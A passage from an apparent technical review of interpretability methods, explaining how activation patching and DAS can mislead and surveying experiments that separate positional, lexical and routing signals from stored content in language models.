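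Patching the residual stream can also mislead, because the stream is a bottleneck only for its own token, and later layers can still get the same information from other tokens.

However, having a larger effect than the whole vector doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small also had a larger effect, 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent for the whole vector. The suspect direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole vector, so comparing effect sizes wouldn't detect it. A large effect where the whole vector has none is a much stronger warning than an effect moderately larger than the whole vector's.

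Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, took a more direct approach and planted unused paths in four models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit activates only when a value inside the network exceeds its maximum across normal runs on the test prompts. The paths therefore don't affect those runs, and switching them off shows which successful patches depended on them.

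One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the planted paths produced unusual values in individual units, more than half of the model's preference for the answer came from those paths in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS successes. In a task about singular and plural verbs, where the natural signal is stronger, the share of such successes was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 Small but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that DAS will often rely on an otherwise unused path when an easy one exists, but not how often ordinary models contain such paths.

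To test this, Liu and Chen patched unmodified models and forced each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer. They counted a success as suspicious if this restriction removed more of the model's preference than the model typically has in a normal run. With standard methods, including DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspicious in any model and task. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from the direction it originally found and from one to four of the directions with the most variation. About 30 per cent of successes on the verb task were then suspicious.

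These low rates are encouraging, but the check can miss most wrong-path successes. In tests with planted paths, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of them when the paths pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination of values was unusual. It also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss the attention effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

Checking that the patched activation looks natural isn't enough either. On the "he" or "she" task, patched activations that succeeded through planted paths tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that succeeded genuinely.

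Another option is to choose the subspace without optimizing for a patch's effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the residual stream into subspaces that share as little information as possible. It argues that values from nearly independent subspaces can mix without producing unnatural activations. It also argues that the method would avoid a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions, because such a mixture shares too much information with the rest of the space. This removes the incentive to find an unused path, but near-independence doesn't guarantee that the model uses the subspace when it runs normally.

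### The test as a procedure

For a direction v in the hidden activations of an MLP with down-projection W, an experimenter can combine these checks as follows:

1. Scale v to length one and patch along it on new prompt pairs. Record both the change in the logit difference and the share of answers that change as predicted.
2. Patch the whole activation at the same site. If v has a clear effect and the whole activation has none, the result is not evidence that the model normally uses this site.
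3. Project v onto the row space of W to get v_row, and subtract this from v to get v_null. Rescale both to length one and patch along each. Patching along v_null must leave the output unchanged, so any effect there means that the code is wrong.
4. On unpatched prompts, measure how much the source and base differ along each rescaled part. If they differ strongly along v_null and hardly at all along v_row, the row-space part is dormant.
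5. Compare the values that later layers receive after the patch with their values in normal runs that give the same answer.
6. Repeat the search with random weights in the MLP, leaving the rest of the model as it is. If the new direction works just as well, the original success says little about what this MLP has learned.

If v_row keeps most of the effect and varies in normal runs, an unused path is an unlikely explanation. A large loss in step 3 is a reason to suspect v, but not enough on its own to reject it. The case against the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small is convincing because the results for the whole activation, the downstream values and the random weights all support it.

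Step 3 has no exact equivalent in the residual stream, so the experimenter has to identify the components that read the signal and use their matrices instead. Steps 1, 2 and 5 still apply. Repeating the patch while keeping later attention patterns fixed, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, can also help show how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

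## Separating position from content

In GPT-2 Small, the residual-stream direction that held up best under these checks carries the order of two names, not the names themselves. Most of the evidence for separating position from content comes from experiments on entity binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things in a prompt belong together. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model asked who loves pie should answer "Ann". It can't have learned this in training, so the connection between Ann and pie must be in the activations.

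### Token position, order and labels

Suppose a patch changes the answer from "Ann" to "Pete". The patch might have inserted Pete's name, or only information that later layers use to find it. That information could be a token position (Pete is the first token and Ann is the fifth, counting the comma), an order (Pete is in the first pair and Ann in the second), or an abstract label that the model attaches to both members of a pair. Adding a few words at the start of the prompt changes the token positions but not the order. Order and label are harder to separate, because a model might use "second" as the label.

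Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for such labels in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. In their main task, the prompt says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. The prompt pairs each person with a country, but the model must know the capitals from training.

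Feng and Steinhardt first tested token position. LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. They changed these angles to move Alice's activations to Bob's position, and Bob's to Alice's, without altering the activations. If later layers matched people to countries by token position, the answers should have swapped, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which the researchers attribute to a general preference for whichever country comes later.

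Next, they swapped the labels. They averaged the difference between the second and first countries' vectors over 500 samples, then added the result to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Doing the same to the people's names had a similar effect, and doing both at once restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

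After the swap, the model favoured Bangkok for Alice. The added vector was an average over many prompts, so it contained very little information about Bangkok or any other particular city. Someone looking only at the answers could easily have concluded that the patch had overwritten Alice's city.

The labels do not depend on the distance between the members of a pair. In a test with three pairs, label vectors from prompts that list all the people before all the countries gave 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own vectors and 33 per cent for chance. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model seems to bind items without labels.

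The position test doesn't show that the labels are independent of order. The researchers moved the activations after the model had computed them, so if an earlier layer had written "first" into Alice's vector, that information would have moved with the vector.

### What the model counts

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that the label encodes order. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven pairs, beginning, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended each prompt with a phrase such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's name in that final phrase and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers, the boxes lay along one of these directions in the order they appeared in the list.

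Moving Box Z's activation one step along this direction made the model answer "stone", and two steps made it answer "map", the third object. The steps had a fixed size, so they sometimes skipped an object or failed to reach the next one. An arbitrary label would only need to match within each pair, so we would not expect the second pair's label to lie between those of the first and third.

To separate order from token position, Dai and colleagues put filler of various lengths, such as "I will find out that", before the list. The activation's value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This rules out absolute token position as what the direction encodes, but not each box's distance from the question, which filler at the start doesn't change.

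In another test, they repeated a dummy sentence about one box, so that the second distinct box in one prompt had the same token position as the third in another. The direction still separated the boxes by order. This test involved no patching, so it only shows what the direction encodes. The direction also separated the boxes by order when the prompt mentioned boxes and objects without saying that any object was in any box, so it doesn't primarily encode the relation between boxes and objects.

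*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) examined whether models count names or facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou asked models questions about passages like this and compared the final token's vector with average vectors for each place in a list. In Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the vector was closer to the average for the fact's place than for the name's place in 96 to 99 per cent of cases.

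Interventions gave the same result in Qwen. Adding a vector for the change in the order of facts produced the predicted answer in 65 per cent of cases, while a vector for the change in the order of names never did. The method worked much less well on these sentences in Llama. Zhou also used filler to make order and token distance correspond to different facts. In Qwen, the vector selected the fact with the right order 72 percentage points more often than the one at the right distance. The margins were smaller in Gemma and Llama.

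### Tea, jam, ale or pie

These experiments show that a patch can carry order, but not that models rely on order alone. The most thorough attempt to separate it from other signals is *Mixing Mechanisms*, which uses prompt pairs like this one:

| Group | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
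| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer without a patch | tea | pie |

The experimenter patches the whole residual stream vector at the final token from the source run into the base run. There are three hypotheses about what the vector carries, and each predicts a different answer:

- In the positional mechanism, the vector carries the place of the group that the question is about. In the source prompt, Ann is in the second group. The second group in the base prompt is Joe's, so the answer should be jam.
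- In the lexical mechanism, the vector carries the word in the question, "Ann". Ann loves ale in the base prompt, so the answer should be ale.
- In the reflexive mechanism, the vector carries a pointer to the answer word itself. The source answer is "pie", which also occurs in the base prompt, so the answer should be pie.

If the patch has no effect, the answer stays tea. This is the same strategy as in the invented landmark model.

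A word's pointer to itself can help a model answer a question such as "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea". The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea", so the model can't write "tea" into the vector at "Tim" for a later head to find. Instead, the token "tea" can copy the pointer from "Tim", and the question's tokens can then copy it from "tea".

Attention-blocking experiments in Gemma 2 2B support this account. When the answer came first in its group, the researchers stopped the query word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence in the list and to the token after that occurrence in layers 8 to 12. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90 per cent even when they blocked attention from the query word to every listed item in all layers. The lexical signal can come from the question word alone, but the reflexive signal has to come from the list.

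### Choosing the layer

The result depends heavily on the layer. If the experimenter patches too late, the final token's vector already contains the retrieved answer, and the model repeats it. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector carried the information used for retrieval in layers 16 to 18. The layer chosen for each model was the last one at which patching did not copy the source answer more often than chance. The best layer differed between models but was the same across tasks.

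Zhou found an equally sharp change in Gemma 3 4B. When a vector from a source prompt with different names and foods was patched in after layer 22, the model often answered with the base prompt's food at the source's position. One layer later, the patched model began its answer with the source's food in 67 per cent of cases. Some answers combined the first word of the source's food with the base's food, such as "baked apple crumble". An experimenter who tested only one of these layers could have concluded that the vector carries position or that it carries content, depending on the layer.

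### Why short lists are misleading

*Mixing Mechanisms* tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. It ran all ten tasks on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, but only two on the other seven models, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. Most prompts listed 20 groups.

The positional mechanism explained nearly all the answers when the patched position was at the start or end of the list, but only about 20 per cent when it was in the middle. Lexical and reflexive answers were more common in the middle, and which of the two prevailed depended on whether the answer came last or first in its group.

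The 20 per cent figure includes only answers from exactly the predicted group. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups, so the position signal still affected the model but had become imprecise. Experimenters should therefore report how far wrong answers are from the predicted position instead of counting them all as failures.

Earlier studies had found strong evidence for a purely positional mechanism, but in lists of two or three groups, which have almost no middle. The new study varied the list from 3 to 20 groups and found that the positional effect in the middle weakened as the list grew. Padding the shorter lists with filler to the length of the 20-group lists changed the results little, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens.

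With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first group. The lexical effect also declined.

### Combining the three signals

To predict which group the patched model would choose, the researchers added the three signals together:

score of group i = position term + lexical term + reflexive term

The position term is a bell curve centred on the patched position, and it is wider for positions in the middle. The lexical term raises the score of only the group containing the source's query word, and the reflexive term does the same for only the group containing the source's answer. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights and the width of the curve to 70 per cent of 8,000 position combinations, and used the rest for validation and testing.

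They measured how closely these probabilities matched the language model's own with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. The results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task were:

| Signals included | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
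| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's claim of 95 per cent agreement comes from the combined model's average of 0.95, which is not the share of individual answers the model predicted. Each target distribution was an average over 150 patched runs, which smooths out differences between prompts. The comparison within the table is still convincing. A model that used only an exact position did slightly worse on average than one that gave every group the same probability, but leaving position out made the fit much worse.

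### A pointer or the answer itself

The pairs above can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from a copy of the word. To tell them apart, the researchers changed "pie" in the source prompt to "cod", which did not occur in the base prompt. Patching in a copy should make the model answer "cod", while a pointer would have nothing in the base prompt to point to. At the layer they had chosen, the patched model did not answer "cod", which favours the pointer explanation.

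Another possible explanation was that the patch carried "cod" but a separate mechanism stopped the model from giving answers that were absent from its prompt. Repeating the patch one layer later, after retrieval, made the model answer "cod", so no such mechanism was blocking that answer.

They also returned to pairs in which the answer did occur in the base prompt, and blocked attention from the final token to that answer. Blocking it at the chosen layer stopped the model from giving the answer that the reflexive mechanism predicts, but blocking it one layer later made no difference. Together, these tests are good evidence that the reflexive signal is a routing signal, even though it picks out one particular word.

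### The mixture depends on the model

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied the same three-way test to 22 models and 29 tasks, again with 20 groups. Among the answers that matched one of the three predictions, the positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models that use the same type of rotary encoding in every layer. In the 9 models that vary the position encoding between layers, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. The positional share ranged from 65 per cent in Qwen2.5 72B to 22 per cent in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

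These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three 665-million-parameter models trained with the same settings. Limiting half of the layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the positional share. Also removing the position encoding from the other half reduced it from about 18 to 10 per cent. The accuracy of a probe for an item's place in the list also fell from 95 to 83 per cent, while that of a probe for the associated object stayed at about 99 per cent.

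All three small models relied mostly on the lexical mechanism, even the one with rotary encoding throughout. Enouen and Galhotra tested them only on the box task, which favours that mechanism. A result from one model and one task is therefore weak evidence about what the same site carries in another model or task. Training data may also change the mix of mechanisms, since *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports a shift from positional to lexical binding when a text model receives visual training.

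### Order and identity inside an attention head

Patching the whole residual stream shows which signals affect the answer, but not how attention heads use them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for order and identity in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Their method compares the average products of the entries of a query q and a key k for tokens that match on some feature with those for tokens that do not:

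ΔC = average of q kᵀ for matches − average of q kᵀ for non-matches

Here the matrix q kᵀ contains the product of every entry of the query with every entry of the key. If the two averages differ only in the feature of interest, subtracting one from the other cancels most other contributions. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ranked by importance, then gives the query and key directions that interact through that feature.

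The prompts listed nine objects and their boxes and asked which box held one of them. To isolate order, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object but shuffled the list, and compared the box in the matching place with the other boxes. To isolate identity, they kept the place the same but changed the queried object, for example from the jam to a pen. In Llama, the order subspace usually had two or three dimensions, and the lexical subspace had nine or ten.

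They then swapped the components of the keys in these subspaces between the correct box and a randomly chosen box. Swapping either the order or the lexical part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping components in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The queried objects in this test had not been used to find the order subspace.

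This experiment changed the keys but not the values, so even the lexical subspace acts as a routing signal here, directing the head's attention according to an object's identity. But Lee and colleagues measured attention, not the model's answer, and studied only heads that often attended to the right box. The two subspaces also left part of the attention scores unexplained.

### The same positional subspace for different operations

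*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tests whether different kinds of sentences share positional signals. Its prompts first describe what is in each box and then add objects with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". A correct answer about Box 1 has to include both the original object and the one added later.

For each source prompt, the researchers separately shuffled the descriptions and the instructions, then replaced every object with a new one. If the final token's vector carries positions, patching it should make the model name the base prompt's objects at the source's positions. Carrying over an object's identity can't produce these answers.

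In CodeLlama 13B, the researchers searched for one subspace that controlled the originally described object and another that controlled the added object. Each subspace controlled the other object nearly as well as the one it was found for. The two subspaces also overlapped strongly in the middle layers where the model used the signal.

The two operations shared hardly any of the attention heads that first attach the objects to their boxes. Different heads can therefore write to the same positional subspace, so patching that subspace doesn't show which heads wrote the signal.

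### Designing the prompt pairs

To find out whether a patch carries position or content, an experimenter can vary each possible signal while keeping the others fixed:

1. Choose pairs for which position, the query word and the answer word predict different groups in the base prompt, none of which gives the unpatched answer. Record the share of each answer, including answers from neighbouring groups.
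2. Put filler between the groups in one of the prompts, so that order and distance from the question point to different groups. Filler before the whole list isn't enough.
3. Replace the query word in the source prompt with one that the base prompt does not contain, such as "Max" for "Ann". A lexical signal then has nothing to match. When the researchers did this in Gemma 2 2B, the model fell back on its imprecise positional signal.
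4. Replace the source answer with a word that is absent from the base prompt, as in the "cod" test, and repeat the patch at the neighbouring layers.
5. Use lists of about 20 groups as well as short ones, and report the results for each place in the list. Ask for the first member of a group in some prompts and the last in others. When comparing lists with different numbers of groups, use filler to keep their length the same.
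6. If the patch uses an average vector, compute it from one set of names and test it on another. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does this when it swaps binding labels. Random vectors of the same length should serve as a control.

All the pairings in these experiments come from the prompt, so the results are not evidence about where a model stores facts in its weights. A prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" contains no list, so there is no order for a patch to change. The problem arises when a study of stored facts puts several subjects in one prompt, for instance by including worked examples before the question. A patch can then switch the model to a different subject, and the model recalls that subject's fact from its weights. For example, when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the labels in the capitals task, Alice's city changed from Paris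 to Bangkok, but the weights that link Thailand to Bangkok stayed the same.

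## Separating routing from content

Some routing signals involve a place in the prompt, while others determine whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory, or whether a fact it has learned reaches the output.

### Patching where a head reads

Routing and content are easiest to separate in an attention head, because an experimenter can patch either the head's whole output or only its attention pattern, meaning the weight it gives each token position.

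*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* compares these patches on prompts where they are expected to produce different answers. In one task, ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" arrange ten people in a circle, and the model has to predict who holds the letter after eight steps. The last step goes from A to B in the base prompt and from C to D in the source prompt, so the correct answers are B and D respectively. The sentence about C is at the same token positions in both prompts, but in the base prompt C passes the letter to E.

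If α is the pattern and V the values, the head's output is αV, and the predictions are:

no patch: α(base) V(base) → B

pattern patch: α(source) V(base) → E

output patch: α(source) V(source) → D

The attention pattern from the source prompt directs the head to the sentence about C. If we patch only this pattern, the head still reads the base prompt's values at that sentence, so it retrieves E. Patching the head's whole output brings in D, because the head already read D in the source run.

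The researchers tested this on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, by patching sixteen heads in its fourth loop. These were the answers for 256 pairs of prompts:

| What they patched | B | D | E | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pattern | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Whole output | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Values only | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Pattern of sixteen other heads in the same layers | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
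| Pattern from the second loop | 137 | 3 | 0 | 116 |

The pattern patch changed the answer to E in 71.1 per cent of cases, and the output patch changed it to D in 93.8 per cent. In small two-layer transformers trained on a similar task, the figures were 77.8 and 80.9 per cent. Patching the values alone never produced D, because the heads were still attending to the sentence about A. Patching in the pattern from the wrong loop often disrupted the answer but never produced E, so E is not simply the model's output whenever a patch disrupts it.

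The researchers chose the sixteen heads because pattern patching had worked on them in other prompts, so the result doesn't show that most heads behave this way. They had also fine-tuned Ouro on the task and trained a linear layer, applied between loops, that helped the model follow eight steps.

With that layer, Ouro answered 251 of another 256 eight-step questions correctly, and without it none. Copying only the sixteen heads' attention patterns from runs with the layer into runs without it gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none. In Ouro, the layer apparently helps by changing where these heads attend. In the small transformers, the corresponding patch raised accuracy from 39.2 to only 61.6 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for the layer itself, so the attention pattern at the patched position explained only part of the layer's effect there.

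### Answering from the prompt or from memory

A model given "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" can answer London from the prompt or Paris from memory. Minder, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a direction that controls this choice. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey an added instruction to either ignore the context or use only the context. They then used essentially DAS to train a single direction in the final token's vector after layer 16, using pairs of prompts that differed only in this instruction.

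For the test, they deleted the instruction and set the projection onto the direction v to a constant c:

patched = base + (c − v·base) v

Every question used the same two settings, c = 6 for the prompt's answer and c = −6 for the answer from memory. A question counted as correct only if both settings gave the right answer. The fine-tuned model scored 83 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when it had the written instructions. The same direction worked in the standard instruction-tuned version of Llama, which had not been trained on this task, and scored 73 per cent there, compared with 45 per cent for written instructions.

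These constants can't contain the facts. The experimenter inserts the same −6 for questions about 23 kinds of relation, from capitals to the makers of products. Two constants can distinguish at most two cases, which is enough to choose between the prompt and memory but not to specify one capital out of hundreds. The answer has to come from the rest of the activation and the weights.

This argument works because the constants are the same for every fact. If the experimenter instead patched in the projection from each source run, one direction could in principle encode every city as a different value. Success on many facts would then be much weaker evidence of routing.

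The order of events across layers also fits a switch. Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the final token was enough to change which answer the model preferred. But when Minder and colleagues decoded the intermediate vectors, the prompt's answer had a low probability until after layer 24. Layer 24 was also important for loading the answer from memory, and they suggest that this layer reads the switch and loads one answer or the other.

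The switching method worked best when the model could copy the answer directly from the prompt. On arithmetic questions with a false premise in the prompt, the fine-tuned model scored only 37 per cent, compared with 53 per cent with instructions. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) reports that two directions, rather than one, are needed to separate the contributions of context and memory across all the ways they can interact. Its evidence comes from how the activations are distributed, not from patching, so it doesn't contradict the result for direct conflicts.

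An experimenter should also test such a switch with several phrasings of the same question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that phrasing alone could change the share of answers drawn from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

### When a routing subspace may contain the fact

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* found separate subspaces for the two sources of an answer, the prompt and the model's stored knowledge, without training on the answers. The prompts state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then end with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" for the model to complete. Without a patch, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the prompt's answer about 60 per cent of the time.

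The researchers took activations from two altered prompts. The first replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model had no stored fact to use. The second replaced only the first mention, so the false claim was no longer about Planck. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace from the first prompt made the model always give the prompt's answer. Patching the same subspace from the second did not change how often the model answered from memory. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the model's use of the prompt.

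This is good evidence that the two sources depend on different subspaces, but it doesn't show that either subspace is only a switch. The model has no stored prize for an invented laureate, so patching from that prompt would remove "Physics" whether the subspace carried a switch, Planck's identity, or the word "Physics" itself. When the researchers looked for other inputs with similar activations in the 256-dimensional subspace, they concluded that it did encode stored knowledge about the current name or phrase.

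A better source prompt would replace Planck with a real laureate in medicine. If the subspace carries content, patching it should tend to produce "Medicine". If it only switches between memory and context, "Medicine" should not appear, because the base prompt still supplies "Physics" from memory and "Literature" from the context.

### Do knowledge neurons route?

Damai Dai, Li Dong and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" in 2022 for MLP neurons in BERT that seemed to store particular facts. They identified these neurons with integrated gradients, which scales a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the answer's probability responds along the way.

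*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the method to only the last of GPT-2 Small's twelve MLP layers, using 20 factual prompts. For each prompt, it listed the 20 highest-scoring of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, although the lists for Paris, Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold should differ if each neuron stored a particular fact.

Balogh then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose by 0.3 to 24.3 points for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two, and fell by 2.1 points for one. He argues that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so zeroing the neurons makes the model more likely to give a factual answer that is already in the residual stream. He concludes that the neurons route knowledge rather than store it.

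The rise is strong evidence that the model doesn't need these neurons to supply the answer. Self-repair can't explain the rise, because no later layer remains to compensate. The recurrence of the same neurons is weaker evidence, because they could still encode different facts in different combinations of activations. Balogh tested this by moving the 20 activations from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's, and the first country's capital gained almost no probability. But he tried only five pairs and describes the test as illustrative.

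The replacement value may also matter. At least three of the recurring neurons are active on about 80 to 90 per cent of tokens, so zero is an unusual value for them. Replacing their activations with their averages might have had a smaller effect than setting them to zero.

Calling these neurons "routing" is also questionable, because there is no later layer for them to direct. The results fit a general adjustment of the output better than a signal about what information to retrieve.

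The experiment has little bearing on the original findings. BERT is a different model that uses the words on both sides of a gap, and Balogh leaves open whether its knowledge neurons store facts. His result also doesn't apply to the middle layers of GPT-2, where Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in causal tracing. He found no comparable group of neurons in any earlier layer and accepts that MLP layers in the middle of a model can promote the correct answer.

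### Removing the content and removing the access to it

If a model stops recalling facts after part of it is removed, that part may have held the facts or only provided access to them. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, built models in which these functions are easier to separate. The models learned about 40,000 invented facts and had a memory of 128 small networks called experts. A matrix called the router scores the experts for each activation vector and selects two.

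Niu set different parts to zero in five trained models and measured recall of single facts, as well as accuracy on new questions that combined two facts:

| Part set to zero | Single facts | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| Experts | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Router | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| MLP layers outside the memory | 20.6% | 0.1% |

With the router set to zero, every expert gets the same score, so the choice of expert no longer depends on the question. The experts are intact, but the model can't select the right one. The router has about 0.15 per cent as many parameters as the memory, yet removing it lowered recall as much as removing all the experts. The drop in recall alone therefore doesn't show whether the router or the experts were removed.

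A more selective test supports the view that the experts hold the facts. Disabling the expert that the router normally favoured for a fact reduced recall to 16.9 per cent on average, while disabling a different expert had little effect.

When Niu deleted a random half of the experts' parameters, the models still recalled 79.1 per cent of single facts but answered only 2.0 per cent of questions that required combining two facts. Failing such a question is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost either fact.

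The amount of recall that survives depends on the method. Switching off the memory's whole contribution left 33 per cent, far more than setting the experts to zero did. Most ordinary MLP layers have no separate router to remove, so an experimenter would first have to identify which part provides access.

### Facts that a model knows in only one phrasing

Access can also fail in an undamaged model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one copy on invented capitals given only in statements such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, they trained both copies identically on new capitals, all given in statements.

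Both copies then completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. On "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen in training, the first scored 0.0 per cent and the second 97.7 per cent. Training the first copy for four times as long in the second stage did not help. The first-stage facts did not have to be true or about capitals. The model scored 90.0 per cent on the same form after first-stage training on currencies, and 63.9 per cent after training on incorrect capitals.

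To find out whether the first copy had the fact available when it failed, Jang and colleagues patched the activation just before the answer, at layer 4:

| Base request | Source of the patch | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "- Capital of X:" | None | 0.0% |
| "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X is" | 96.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | The same wording about a different country | 95.1% |
| "- Capital of X:" | A statement about a currency | 94.6% |
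| "The capital of X is" | None | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X is" | "- Capital of X:" | 2.3% |

The patches from other facts are the most informative. With these patches, the model named the capital of X. If the patched activation contained a capital, the model should have named the source country's capital, so the patch must have restored access to a fact that the model already had. Patching at the country's name had no effect, and neither did a random vector of the same length.

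A single direction accounted for most of the effect. Jang and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting activations for "The value of X:" from activations for "The value of X is". It contains nothing about capitals, but adding it to the failing request raised accuracy from 0.0 to 92.1 per cent. The mechanism varies between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing this direction from the patch still left accuracy at 94.4 per cent, probably because other components also supported the request.

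Part of the effect comes from the difference between "is" and a colon. At layer 4, a patch from a prompt that mentioned no country restored accuracy to 73.4 per cent. By layer 6, that patch recovered only 2 per cent, while patches from prompts about a country recovered 70 to 78 per cent. The later signal therefore involves more than punctuation, but patching only at a single early layer would have overstated the part that punctuation doesn't explain.

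The signal also mattered while the model was learning. During the second stage, the researchers shifted this activation towards its value for a different request form but left the sentences unchanged. Without any patch at test time, accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4 to 94.3 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent after a random shift. How a model can later reach a fact therefore depends partly on how it stored the fact.

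*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models organise storage itself partly by task format, even for facts learned in ordinary pretraining. A model that fails on a new phrasing may therefore have no usable record of the fact for that format. The patches rule this out for the invented capitals, because the same weights gave the right answer once the activation changed. For other facts, an experimenter has to test this, because the failure alone doesn't show whether the record is missing or the model failed to reach it.

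### Brackets and the timing of a removal

Sometimes removing a routing signal has no effect because the model has already used it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

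Linear probes on the vectors after the second layer could partly recover the number of open brackets and the distance between two brackets in the nesting. Removing the directions that carried the number of open brackets did not change long-distance accuracy (accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart). Removing a two-dimensional subspace for nesting distance did not change it either, although removing random two-dimensional subspaces reduced it by about 20 percentage points on average.

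The researchers then stopped the second layer's head from attending to the matching open bracket. Accuracy fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position. They conclude that the model depends on attention to this bracket much more than on the directions their probes found.

But when Sharma and colleagues removed the same directions from the head's queries and keys, the head's share of attention on the right bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Timing may explain the difference. The probes used vectors from after the second layer, when the head has already attended to the bracket, so a removal at that point can't change where it attended. The query and key test still needs a comparison with random subspaces, because it removed 8 to 32 of only 64 dimensions.

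Blocking attention to the right position also prevents the head from getting the bracket's type, so blocking alone does not separate routing from content. The large drop shows that the model needs something from that position. Only a pattern patch can show what happens when the head reads a different position while the values stay the same.

The researchers repeated the test on subject–verb agreement. In three of four trained models, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, accuracy fell to chance only when they blocked it in both layers, because that model had learned to do part of the task in the first layer.

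### Checks for a routing claim

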